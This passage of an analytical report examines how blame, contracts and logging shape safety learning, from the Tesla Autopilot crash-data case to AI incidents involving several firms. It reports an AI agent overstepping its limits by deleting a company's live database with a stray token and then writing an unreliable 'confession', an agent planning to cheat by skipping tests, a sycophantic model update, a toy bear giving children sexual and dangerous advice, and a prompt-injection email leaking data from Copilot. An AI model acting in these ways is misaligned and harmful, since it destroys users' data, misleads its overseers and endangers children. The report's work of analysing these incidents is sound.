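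A hacker known online as greentheonly, who had spent years taking apart Autopilot computers, helped recover the snapshot. Thadani and Siddiqui, in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, report that he found it within minutes on a laptop in a Starbucks near Miami airport. They also report an Autopilot engineer's testimony that someone at Tesla had probably deleted the copy in the company's central database on purpose. Tesla's lawyer called the company "clumsy" but denied any impropriety.

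Judge Beth Bloom found too little evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, but she found the company negligent and ordered it to pay what the victims had spent on recovering and testing the snapshot. She refused their request to decide the case against Tesla as a punishment, partly because they had the data three months before the trial.

The recovered data improved the evidence but did not end the dispute. It showed that the car detected a parked vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away, which at 62 miles per hour is slightly under two seconds and about 1.3 seconds before impact. But the software planned a path straight through the vehicle. The victims' lawyers said the car should have warned McGee that the road was ending. Tesla said the data proved that an attentive driver would have had time to react. Tesla (2025) also stressed that McGee had his foot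 on the accelerator, and that in the last 75 seconds the car had given him four visual warnings and one audible warning to pay attention.

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. CBT News put the compensation at $42.6 million and the punitive damages at $200 million. In February 2026 Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, and Tesla appealed. That July, business groups led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) asked the appeals court to set the verdict aside. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also asked the court to set it aside, or at least reduce the punitive damages. The appeal is still pending.

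The public nearly didn't learn any of this. Tesla had offered a confidential settlement, which Angulo and the Benavides family say they refused because they wanted people to know what had happened. Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025) reported that Tesla in turn rejected a $60 million settlement. Tesla has settled at least four similar cases before trial. The victims' lawyers got the snapshot only because the car's own copy was still recoverable more than five years after the crash, even though the software had marked it for deletion.

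### Did the lawsuit make anyone safer?

The benefit to safety is harder to show than the benefit to the victims. The snapshot came to light five and a half years after the crash. By then Tesla had carried out its 2023 Autopilot recall, after a federal investigation that did not depend on this case. But the trial put hours of testimony about Autopilot's design on the public record, which other victims' lawyers and perhaps other carmakers can use.

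The verdict may also change how companies treat crash data. In its request for a new trial, Tesla complained that three witnesses had testified only about the missing data, and that the accusation of a cover-up had inflamed the jury. A person familiar with the company's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute had probably affected the verdict significantly. If companies expect juries to react this way, concealing data becomes riskier, much as a penalty would make silence less attractive to the component maker in the earlier example.

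Companies could respond by keeping better track of their data or by making it harder for outsiders to reach. The hacker says that Tesla has since tightened access, and that he could not extract the same data from a car that crashed today. If he is right, families in future cases will depend more on Tesla to find the data.

Another Florida lawsuit shows how weak that position can be. In September and November 2023, a judge ordered Tesla to produce documents. CleanTechnica (2025) reported that the company delivered 123,000 pages of testing documents, photographs and videos in July 2025. In October 2025, the judge found that Tesla had wilfully or deliberately disregarded the orders. Other companies can learn very little about a competitor's accident from files that take nearly two years to reach a courtroom.

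### Does fear of punishment reduce reporting?

Opponents of blame reply, with good reason, that lawsuits deal with harm somebody has already noticed, while safety depends on people reporting small errors and near misses that no outsider will see, and that people who expect punishment will keep quiet about them.

Amy Edmondson found evidence for this when she compared eight nursing units in two hospitals for *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996). She expected better-led teams to make fewer mistakes with drugs, but their units had more recorded errors. Further interviews and observation, by a researcher who did not know the error rates, suggested that this was because nurses in some units talked openly about mistakes, while those in others feared punishment and hid them. A comparison of eight units can't separate the effect of punishment from other differences between good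 and bad managers, but it does show that a unit may record few errors because its staff are afraid to report them. A later study described in Cambridge Judge Business School's *Learning from workplace failure* (2019) also found that employees could learn from failure if their teams made it safe to discuss and gave them the information they needed.

Evidence about companies, however, suggests that enforcement can encourage reporting. The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that find and report their own violations. In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel compared facilities that used this programme with facilities that did not. Facilities were more likely to report themselves if regulators had recently taken enforcement measures against them, and also if the law gave them immunity for what they reported.

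Both the threat of punishment and protection from it therefore raised reporting. These results are consistent if people report when they expect to fare better by confessing than by risking being caught. A facility that expects an inspector to find a violation anyway gains by reporting it first, especially if the report brings immunity. A nurse who could keep a minor drug error hidden gains nothing by admitting it to a punitive manager. But the programme concerned violations of known rules, where the facility could usually tell what it had done wrong. A component maker that suspects an interaction failure may not know whether it did anything wrong.

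### When does blame help more than it hurts?

Blame should improve safety most when responsibility is fairly clear. A company that controls the fault, and can't plausibly blame anyone else, saves money by finding and fixing it. When two firms both contributed, each can gain more by investigating the other's part than its own. These investigations can still produce good evidence, as they did when Ford and Firestone challenged each other's measurements of tyre temperature, but possibly nobody will study how the parts behave together. Dividing duties clearly before an accident would help, provided that someone is assigned to test the parts together.

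The effect of legal pressure also depends on who holds the evidence. It works well when the victim or the other company has an independent copy, or at least knows what to ask for. The Benavides family's lawyers knew that the snapshot should exist and eventually found the car's computers. By contrast, Takata's customers relied for years on test reports that the supplier had falsified. When one company holds the only record, the outcome depends on whether a court, regulator or insider can get it released.

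More companies can learn from a lawsuit when its findings are public. A confidential settlement can still teach the company that pays it, if its lawyers tell its engineers what they found, as some of the hospitals Schwartz studied arranged. Other companies using the same part learn nothing from it, and a trial may inform them years too late. A short factual warning soon after the accident usually helps them more than a verdict, but a lawsuit often discourages such warnings.

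## Why is it hard to tell a model's fault from an integrator's?

The Benavides family's lawyers could recover the missing crash data because one car still held a copy. In an AI product, several companies each hold part of the record, and some may keep their part for only a month. Even a complete record may not show who was at fault, because a model and the product around it can fail together even if the model works well enough in other products and the product works well enough with other models.

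### Who controls and logs each part of a request

In a hypothetical case, a software company sells pharmacies an assistant that answers patients' messages and can reorder their medicines. The assistant runs on another company's language model. A patient asks for more of her usual blood pressure tablets, and the assistant orders the dose she took last year, which is twice her current one. The software company is the integrator and the pharmacy is the deployer.

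The patient typed one sentence, but the order depended on at least seven things.

| Layer | In this case | Who controls it | Who can log it |
|---|---|---|---|
| User input | The patient's message | The patient | Integrator and model provider |
| System prompt | Standing instructions to the assistant | Integrator | Integrator and model provider |
| Retrieved documents | The patient's prescriptions | The pharmacy keeps them; the integrator decides which to fetch | Pharmacy and integrator |
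| Provider's filters | Screening for harmful requests and answers | Model provider | Model provider |
| Model version | The model that chose the dose | The provider builds and runs it; the integrator selects it | Provider; the integrator may see only a version name |
| Tools | The ordering system | Integrator or an outside supplier | Each company logs its own side |
| Permissions | Whether a pharmacist must approve an order | Pharmacy, within the integrator's options | Pharmacy and integrator |

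The integrator can read the model's inputs and outputs but can't inspect the provider's filters or servers. The provider can inspect them but doesn't know that the patient received the wrong tablets.

Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, give the example of a workplace mental health chatbot. An employee writes, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." A database adds recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and an outside AI service classifies the case as a crisis. The chatbot's model writes a reply that would suit a crisis, and the company files a formal report about ordinary stress. Testing the model alone would find nothing wrong with its reply, while testing the whole chatbot might catch the mistake but not show which component, or combination of components, produced it.

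### A replay test with two changes

Suppose that in the month before the pharmacy's error, the provider released a new model, which the integrator adopted. The integrator also changed its settings so that the assistant reads a patient's whole prescription history, oldest first, instead of only the current prescription. To separate the effects of the two changes, the companies run 10,000 saved requests through all four combinations of old and new model and settings, and count the wrong doses from each.

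| | Old settings | New settings |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| New model | 0.3% | 4% |

The provider can truthfully say that its new model alone added only 0.2 percentage points to the failure rate, and the integrator can say that its new settings alone added only 0.1. The integrator can also blame the model for nearly all the failures, because with the new settings in place, the new model raised the rate from 0.2% to 4%. The provider can blame the settings in the same way, because with the new model in place, they raised the rate from 0.3% to 4%. This is an interaction failure, because the old model handles a long history and the new model handles a single prescription, but the new model fails much more often when given a long history.

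The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides a joint result by averaging what each participant adds over every order in which they could have joined. Here there are two orders:

- If the model changes first, it adds 0.2 points and the settings then add 3.7.
- If the settings change first, they add 0.1 points and the model then adds 3.8.

The model's average is (0.2 + 3.8) / 2 = 2.0 points, and the settings' average is (0.1 + 3.7) / 2 = 1.9. Together they account for the whole rise of 3.9 points.

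Of the 3.9 points, 3.6 appear only when both changes are present, and the method always splits such points evenly. The nearly equal shares therefore don't show that the companies are about equally to blame. The result also depends on how people count the changes. Suppose the new settings were counted as two changes, a longer history and a shorter system prompt, and the 3.6 points needed both of them as well as the new model. The method would then split the 3.6 points three ways. The model's share would fall to 1.4 points and the integrator's would rise to 2.5, although neither company had done anything differently.

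Fault depends on things the Shapley value leaves out, such as whether the provider warned that its new model handled long documents differently, and whether the integrator had agreed to test each new version. Reed and colleagues would allocate responsibility by each company's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent the harm, of which the Shapley value measures only contribution.

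The Shapley split is also a poor guide to repair. Restoring the old settings would cut the failure rate to 0.3%, and restoring the old model would cut it to 0.2% but might make other companies' products worse. The pharmacy could also require a pharmacist to approve any order that differs from the current prescription. That would catch many of the wrong doses, including some that occurred before either change. The Shapley split gives no share to the permission to process these orders without approval, because nobody changed that permission.

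A simpler proposal is to test the model on its own. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg suggest keeping the base version of a model so that investigators can replay a harmful output. If the base model behaves well under standard tests, they think it reasonable to blame the company that customised it, with some exceptions, such as when the provider failed to warn of known limits. This should work when the customisation alone causes the harm. In the pharmacy case, it would wrongly clear the provider, because the new model fails only 0.3% of the time with the old settings. But Hacker and Holweg also describe every output as a joint product of the two companies, and they recommend that the companies jointly test the base and modified models. Joint testing would do more to catch such a failure.

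AI companies have found combinations like this inside their own products. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made its GPT-4o model flatter users. It said that changes that had each looked beneficial may have caused the problem "when combined". A year later, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of its programming tool Claude Code, telling the model to keep its final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no harm. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the line hurt code quality when combined with other prompt changes. Engineers found this by removing lines one at a time and running a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. Anthropic could test any combination because it was both model provider and integrator, but an outside integrator usually can't.

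### Why a real replay is harder

The invented test assumes that both companies still have everything they need. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what investigators would want after an AI agent, a system that acts through tools, causes harm: the complete inputs and outputs of each component, the exact versions of the model and system, settings such as the one that controls randomness, a log of recent changes, and details of each tool and what it returned. Much of this is missing from public accounts. When researchers showed that a malicious email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal private data, the public advisories explained the attack but did not give outsiders enough information to tell whether the model had failed to recognise the hidden instructions or had recognised and obeyed them.

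Language models also give different answers to the same request. If every request in the pharmacy case had a 4% chance of failing, an engineer who reran the patient's message 20 times would still have a 44% chance of seeing no error. AECL's engineers also had trouble reproducing the Therac-25's failures. Detecting small differences in error rates takes far more runs. In 1,000 requests, the old combination would produce about one wrong dose and the new model with the old settings about three, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

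Two of the four combinations need the old model, so if the provider has retired it, nobody outside the company can run them. If the provider changed the model without announcing it, the integrator may not know there are two versions to compare.

Logs may also be deleted before anyone asks for them. In 2025 Ezell and colleagues reported that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements to store nothing by default. A pharmacy has good privacy reasons to want such an agreement, but after a wrong dose it would have to rely on its own records and the integrator's. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping full logs for a default period, and for longer when an investigation needs more time or the use is riskier, as with financial decisions.

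Asking the model what happened is a poor substitute for checking the logs. The reasoning that many models write out before they act can be useful evidence. In one evaluation, an OpenAI agent's written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat by skipping tests. But Ezell and colleagues cite research showing that written reasoning doesn't always match what produced the answer, and that training a model not to write about cheating can teach it to hide the cheating. An explanation the model gives afterwards deserves even less trust. If an AI agent deletes a company's data, as happened at the software firm PocketOS, investigators still need the logs, even if the agent's apology sounds like a confession.

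### What the contracts leave with the integrator

Standard contracts give integrators little help with this. The table compares Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as they stood in November 2026, with the services agreement OpenAI published in May 2025 and OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026). The January 2026 version of the services agreement keeps the limit on liability and the rule on deleting content, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms.

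| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI | What stays with the integrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warranty | "As is", with no promise of accuracy | The service will match its documentation; otherwise "as is" | Checking that answers suit the product |
| Liability cap | 12 months' fees, except for indemnities | 12 months' fees, except for indemnities, gross negligence and wilful misconduct | Most losses above the cap |
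| Provider's indemnity | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims | Claims for injury |
| Customer's indemnity | Claims over its data or prohibited uses | Claims over its application, its data or prohibited uses | Some of the provider's legal costs as well as its own |
| Permitted uses | Only those its usage policy allows | Not intended for diagnosis or treatment | The risk of a sensitive use |
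| Logs | Destroys the customer's content on request, with exceptions | Deletes the customer's content within 30 days of the contract's end, with exceptions | Keeping its own records |

Both providers limit their indemnity further when a claim arises from combining their service with another company's technology. OpenAI also withdraws its cover for outputs if the customer disabled or ignored safety features OpenAI provided. Integrators combine models with other technology, so they should expect arguments about these exceptions even in a copyright case.

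Suppose the pharmacy's software company pays $300,000 a year for the model and faces a $5 million claim from injured patients. Under Anthropic's terms, the company could recover at most $300,000 from Anthropic, or 6% of the claim. Under OpenAI's terms of May 2025, it might have to cover OpenAI's losses too, because the claim concerns the company's own application. OpenAI could also argue that reordering medicine is part of treatment, while the company would call it clerical work. The patients haven't signed either contract, so they may still be able to sue the model provider directly.

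The liability caps probably have mixed effects on safety learning. A model provider whose liability is capped risks much less by telling its customer about a fault than the component maker with the old test result did, but it also has less reason to look for faults.

OpenAI's promise to notify customers of changes is also weak. It will email a customer when an update "materially reduces the Services functionality", and the customer then has five business days to decide whether to end the contract. The pharmacy's new model would probably not count as such an update, since OpenAI could show that it was better overall. An integrator that ends its contract after an accident also starts the 30-day period for deleting its data.

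Both companies' confidentiality clauses could prevent an integrator from sharing a provider's private explanation. The May 2025 agreement also bars either side from making public statements about the relationship without written permission. These clauses may never have stopped a safety warning, but they resemble the terms that Congress banned for health record software.

Large customers may negotiate better terms, but smaller ones have little leverage because model providers hold most of the technical knowledge, testing resources and bargaining power, according to *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026). The paper adds that the EU AI Act gives integrators only limited documentation and relies on written agreements between the companies to fill the gap.

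### One fault in many products

A few companies make the leading models, and many products depend on them. Hopkins and colleagues note that these products often come with little documentation of which models they use. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) also finds that software projects' dependence on particular models is often implicit and poorly tracked. Two integrators can therefore have the same fault in their products without knowing that they share a supplier.

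A fault is even harder for the provider or the integrator to notice when it is rare. If a fault in a model spoils one answer in 10,000, and each product using the model handles 2,000 requests a day, each integrator gets one bad answer every five days on average and may reasonably treat it as noise. Across 500 such products, there are 100 bad answers a day. Only the provider handles enough requests to see the pattern, just as Airbus heard of more Pitot tube failures than any single airline did. But the provider may not know which answers were bad, since a wrong dose looks like any other dose until somebody compares it with the patient's record.

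Providers therefore depend on reports from people who use the products. In a 2025 study of generative AI cloud services, Yan and colleagues found that people had reported 38.3% of incidents and automated monitors the rest. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), which cites that study, lists as an open question whether harm from one model across many separate products should count as one incident or many. If the 500 integrators each file a report that doesn't name the model version, nobody can add up the reports.

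### Anthropic's degraded answers in 2025

In August 2025 some users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain that the answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* gives an unusually detailed account of why. The company found three separate faults, all in the systems that ran the models:

- From 5 August, it sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that it had set up for much longer documents. This affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first. A routine change in how Anthropic spread its traffic made things worse on 29 August, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour two days later.
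- On 25 August, a wrong setting on some servers caused occasional nonsense, such as Thai characters in the middle of an English answer.
- Also on 25 August, new code exposed a hidden fault in a compiler, the software that prepares the model to run on a particular chip. The system sometimes discarded the most likely next word. An earlier workaround had been hiding this fault since December 2024, and engineers removed it because they thought they had solved the underlying problem.

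An integrator's product could have got worse even though the integrator had changed nothing and the model's name had stayed the same. The effects also depended on where the integrator bought access. Misrouted requests peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 traffic on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's, and the other two faults did not affect those services. Two integrators who compared results could each have concluded that the other had broken its own product. Rerunning a request might also have misled them, because the compiler fault appeared and disappeared depending on unrelated conditions, including whether engineers had debugging tools switched on.

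Anthropic itself took weeks to recognise the pattern. Its tests did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Its privacy rules limited when engineers could read users' conversations, particularly those not submitted as feedback. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but nobody immediately connected them with the change in traffic. The company posted notices on its status page in September, including *Model output quality* (2025), and published the full explanation on 17 September, six weeks after the first fault began.

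This disclosure compares well with most of the cases in cars and medical software. Anthropic explained the causes, gave figures for other companies' cloud services as well as its own, and admitted that it had relied too much on unreliable tests. It did so without a lawsuit. Openness also exposed it to fairly little liability, since nobody had reported an injury and its contracts limited what it could owe. It also had a commercial reason to explain, because it wanted to assure users that it never lowered quality to cope with heavy demand. The account is the company's own, and integrators still had to work out for themselves which of their past answers the faults had spoiled.

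Anthropic promised more sensitive tests, constant checks on the systems customers use, and better tools for investigating complaints. There was still a similar delay in the spring of 2026, when Claude Code got worse for some users. This time the causes were in the product around the model: the prompt line about short answers, a lower default for how long the model reasoned, and a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning. Anthropic again found the first complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation, and its tests did not reproduce the problems at first. Anthropic's engineers needed more than a week to find the deletion bug because two unrelated experiments hid it.

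Stella Laurenzo, a user with better evidence than most, analysed the records of 6,852 Claude Code sessions and found that the tool had shifted from studying code before changing it to editing straight away. InfoQ (2026) reported that Anthropic's account did not confirm all of her claims, but that the symptoms matched closely. The records could show when the tool's behaviour changed, but identifying the cause took tests that only Anthropic could run.

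## What have AI companies disclosed and fixed after incidents involving several firms?

When Claude Code got worse, Anthropic had made both the model and the product, so it had no other company to blame and could fix the problem without anyone else's agreement. Many AI products involve more than one company. In the cases below, fixes mostly came from whichever firm could make them alone, and outsiders learned more about the fixes than about what had caused the problems.

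### A database deleted in nine seconds

On 24 April 2026 an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings. Cursor, the integrator, had built Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 into the programming tool that PocketOS was using. A fourth company, Railway, hosted the database.

Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, gave his account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. It ran into a mismatch in its login credentials and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token for adding and removing web domains, but one command with it deleted the live data and apparently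 the backups too.

Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms the last part of this story. The earlier part relies on Crane's account, because Railway received the agent's command but had no obvious way to see what the agent had been working on.

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| The agent found a token on a PocketOS machine and used it to delete a live volume | Crane and Railway |
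| The token gave access to the whole account | Crane and Railway |
| Railway carried out the command at once, with no way to undo it | Crane and Railway |
| The deletion destroyed the backups | Crane at first; Railway later recovered the data |
| The agent hit a credential mismatch during a routine task | Crane |
| Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything | Crane and the agent's "confession"; Railway repeats it |
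| The agent assumed the deletion would affect only the test copy | The "confession" alone |

The "confession" is the agent's reply when Crane asked why it had done this. The agent wrote that it had guessed instead of checking, and added, "I violated every principle I was given". Such a reply is weak evidence of what happened. Goudet Alvim (2026), in *Bad Vibes*, objected even to the word "confession", arguing that an agent can no more confess than a beetle walking across a keyboard can.

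The answer is also odd because the safety rule the agent quoted at most length forbids destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, and deleting a Railway volume is not a git command. The rule may have been too narrow, which would be a more useful finding than disobedience, but confirming this would require the agent's full logs and some repeated runs.

### Four companies and a long list of faults

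Crane blamed both suppliers, though he blamed Railway more, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. He complained that the guardrails against destructive actions advertised in Cursor's documentation hadn't worked. He added that a Cursor employee had admitted a critical bug in a related safety feature the previous December. He also complained that Railway deleted live data without asking for confirmation, kept backups in the same volume as the data, and issued tokens with unlimited permissions. Railway had promoted a service for connecting AI agents to its platform the day before the deletion. Crane left Anthropic's responsibility for a later post and said he had contacted lawyers.

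Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permissioned token had called an old part of the system (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). That description puts the agent and the token on the customer's side, but Railway also admitted weaknesses of its own. Customers had 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume through its website, but this delay didn't apply when software sent the same command.

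The companies disagree about the tokens. Crane wrote that every Railway token was in effect a master key. Abdelwahab replied that customers could already limit a token to one project or environment, though the screen for creating tokens did not make this obvious. Crane was therefore wrong that Railway had no narrower tokens, but he seems to have been right that he could not create an ordinary token limited to managing domains, since Abdelwahab lists no such option.

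Cursor and Anthropic stayed out of the argument. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from either when it reported the recovery in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), and ABC News asked both for comment but did not report a reply. They may have had nothing useful to say yet, or their lawyers may have advised silence after Crane mentioned his own. The agent itself explained why it chose to delete something, although the two firms were best placed to do so.

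Many readers blamed Crane, a view quoted in the headline of Baba Aissa (2026), *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* ("It's entirely this guy's fault"). In *AI Can't Be Accountable, So We Must Be*, the blogger genxjamerican (2026) pointed out that Crane never explained what the routine task was, or why a credential mismatch led to a deletion when it should have produced an error message. The blogger also thought PocketOS should have planned to keep its database somewhere other than Railway. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* treated the poorly supervised agent as only one cause of the disaster, which fits the evidence better than blaming a single culprit. A narrower token, a delay before deletion or a separate recent backup would have kept the consequences of the agent's mistake minor.

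### What Railway changed

Railway recovered the data about two days after the deletion. Both Cooper and Crane said this took 30 minutes once they were in touch. That figure makes Railway's response look slightly faster than it was, because Crane had alerted Cooper on X within ten minutes of the loss and quoted a reply from him, and more than 30 hours later Railway still could not say whether recovery was possible. Before the data was recovered, Crane published a post that millions of people saw. Public blame probably helped get the right person's attention, although Railway might have recovered the data anyway. Until the recovery, PocketOS worked from a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent a day helping rental firms rebuild their bookings from payment records and emails.

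The data survived because Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site. Abdelwahab said the ordinary backups still existed but appeared to be gone because of how the old command worked. Railway changed that command so that all deletions now wait 48 hours. It also delayed the deletion of backups and promised to make it clearer what each token can do. Cooper said the further improvements he was discussing with Crane were already in development before the incident.

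The 48-hour delay is a good fix because it protects every Railway customer from a wrong command sent by any agent, script or engineer. It works even if nobody knows why the agent acted as it did, much as Airbus's new software protected the A330 from data spikes that nobody could explain. But it doesn't protect data kept elsewhere. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported in September 2026 that a Claude Code agent had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds.

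Other companies can at least find the PocketOS case, because the AI Incident Database and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, both list it. The AI-written summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) gives the cause as the agent "misinterpreting a routine task", although nobody had established this.

### Invented sentences in medical notes

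Errors in medical notes are much harder to notice than the data loss at PocketOS. Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, sometimes transcribes sentences that nobody spoke. In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Allison Koenecke and colleagues ran it on 13,140 short recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole invented phrases or sentences, and the researchers judged 38% of these inventions harmful, for instance because they added violence or a false medical detail. Inventions were more likely in recordings with long pauses.

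A medical appointment is much longer than one of these recordings, so the chance of an invention during an appointment could be well above 1%. If an appointment were equivalent to 50 recordings, each with an independent 1% chance of an invention, the chance of at least one would be 39%. The true figure for a particular medical product could be much lower or higher, because its maker may have adapted the model and patients differ.

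OpenAI advised against using its transcription model Whisper in high-risk settings, such as those where decisions based on an inaccurate transcript could do serious damage. The French company Nabla nevertheless used it to build a tool that writes up doctors' conversations with patients. The Associated Press reported in October 2024 that more than 30,000 clinicians were using the tool, and that it had transcribed an estimated seven million visits.

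Nabla told the news agency that it knew OpenAI's Whisper could invent text and was working on the problem. It had trained its version further on medical language, and it required doctors to edit and approve each note. But it also erased the original audio, which its technology chief said was for "data safety reasons". A doctor who doubted a sentence in a note the next day could not check it against the recording. Nor could an investigator use the recording to work out whether the mistake came from Whisper, Nabla's further training or the patient. Privacy is a serious reason to delete recordings of medical appointments, but keeping them for a few days, until the doctor had checked the note, would have protected privacy nearly as well.

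OpenAI's advice and Nabla's approval step each left the checking to someone else, and ultimately to the doctor. This resembles the health record vendors' "learned intermediary" argument. Both have the same weakness, because an invented sentence can look ordinary on the screen and the doctor may miss it.

When Koenecke's team repeated its tests of Whisper in December 2023, most of the recordings that had caused the model to invent text no longer did. In March 2025 OpenAI released newer speech models that it said made fewer errors. But OpenAI had published Whisper for anyone to download, and companies running their own copies do not automatically get these improvements. OpenAI cannot recall those copies as a carmaker recalls airbags, and it may not know who has them.

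### The talking bear

The model provider did have a way to act against the integrator of Kumma, a talking teddy bear. The integrator, the Singapore company FoloToy, sold the bear with a choice of AI models from several suppliers. For *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), testers from the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, talked to Kumma and other AI toys. With some prompting, the bear explained sexual fetishes in detail and, in one conversation, asked which would be the most fun to explore. It also gave tips on finding knives, pills and matches.

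OpenAI suspended FoloToy within days. It told journalists that FoloToy had violated its policies, which forbid using OpenAI's services to endanger or sexualise anyone under 18, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025). FoloToy took its AI toys off the market and announced a safety audit.

OpenAI's suspension of FoloToy implied that the integrator was at fault. Landymore reported in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* that the sexual conversations came from OpenAI's GPT-4o, while the advice about knives, pills and matches came from a model by the French company Mistral. Since models from two companies failed in the same toy, FoloToy's own safeguards were probably poor, but that doesn't clear the models, which both produced dangerous answers.

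The toys were back on sale after about a week. FoloToy said it had strengthened its content filters and added safety rules through its cloud system. Landymore found two versions of OpenAI's newer GPT-5.1 among the model choices on FoloToy's website, but neither company would confirm that OpenAI had lifted the suspension. Gizmodo's *AI Teddy Bear That Talked Fetishes and Knives Is Back* reported that the site still described the toys as "powered by GPT-4o", so a parent could not tell which model was in the bear.

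The repair seems to have fixed the answers that caused the scandal. *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* reports that when PIRG tested the bear again in December, it no longer explained fetishes or how to light matches. But if FoloToy changed the model and its own filters together, the retest cannot show which change stopped those answers. Another toymaker would want to know, because it might use the same filters with a different model, or the same model with different filters.

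### Did cutting off FoloToy teach anyone else?

OpenAI stopped a dangerous use of its model faster than most regulators could have. A toymaker that read the news would have learned that it could lose its supplier after a scandal, but little about how to build a safer toy, since OpenAI did not disclose the terms of the suspension and FoloToy described its repairs only in general terms. An integrator that finds a similar problem in its own tests might reasonably hesitate to tell its provider about it and ask for help, because the provider could respond by switching off its product.

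OpenAI does not seem to have become much stricter about new customers either. In 2026 PIRG tried signing up as a developer with five companies. Futurism reported that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked "no substantive vetting questions", while Anthropic asked what the testers planned to build and whether it was for children. The testers then made a chatbot posing as a teddy bear on three of the platforms, taking under 15 minutes on each. In *AI chatbots aren't for kids*, PIRG's president, Faye Park (2026), complained that AI companies were outsourcing child safety to firms the public knows nothing about.

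Better vetting might not have kept GPT-4o out of Kumma, because customers can easily lie on a form. But it would at least have given OpenAI a list of other toymakers using the same model, whom it could have warned once PIRG had shown what could go wrong in one bear.

U.S. senators also took up the wider problem of AI toys. In a March 2026 letter to the Federal Trade Commission, members of the U.S. Senate (2026) noted that a search for AI toys on Amazon returned over 2,000 results, and that OpenAI said ChatGPT was not meant for children under 13. A month earlier, other senators had written to FoloToy's chief executive seeking clarification on questions they had first asked in December, mainly about children's data. PIRG, which had no product to defend, did more than either OpenAI or FoloToy to spread the lesson.

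### "Working as intended"

Providers and integrators also disagree about whether a fault exists. In April 2026 the security firm OX Security reported a weakness in software that Anthropic publishes to help developers connect AI models to outside tools. If a product passed unchecked instructions to this software, an attacker could run commands on the computer running the product. Anthropic answered that the software was behaving as expected and that developers were responsible for checking what they passed to it.

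Anthropic had a point, because software that starts other programs must be able to run commands, and only the integrator knows which commands its product needs. OX Security replied that one change at the source would have protected every product built on it, including those whose makers never read the warning. Some integrators fixed their own products, but each of the others had to discover for itself that it had the same problem.

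Anthropic addressed who had a duty to check the input, while OX Security addressed who could prevent the most harm. As in the scooter case, the company with the duty and the company that could prevent the most harm were different.

### Where learning stalled

| Step | PocketOS | Whisper and Nabla | FoloToy | Anthropic's connection software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | PocketOS, after losing its data | University researchers and journalists | A consumer group | A security firm |
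| Explain | Railway explained the deletion but not the agent's decision | Researchers linked inventions to pauses; deleted audio hid errors in notes | Neither company said which part had failed | The security firm explained it; Anthropic disputed that it was a fault |
| Disclose | Crane the next day, Railway three days later | A research paper and the press | The consumer group's report | The security firm's report |
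| Fix | A 48-hour delay for every customer | Better models, but old copies remain | New filters, and apparently newer models | Some integrators fixed their own products |
| Check and spread | Listed in public databases; a similar deletion elsewhere in September | No way to update every copy | A retest of the bear; sign-up checks still weak | Left to each integrator |

Outsiders found three of the four problems, partly because these are the cases the public heard about. Firestone and Takata had claims or test results years before the public did, whereas an AI company may not know what its model is doing in another company's product, such as a toy bear.

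The companies did worst at explaining what went wrong. Railway described its own part well but could not explain the model's behavior. FoloToy and OpenAI could each have explained part of Kumma's failure, but neither did so in any detail. Commercial embarrassment seems to have been enough to keep these accounts short, even without a lawsuit, though it also got the bear taken off the shelves and the database restored.

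### What companies tell their investors

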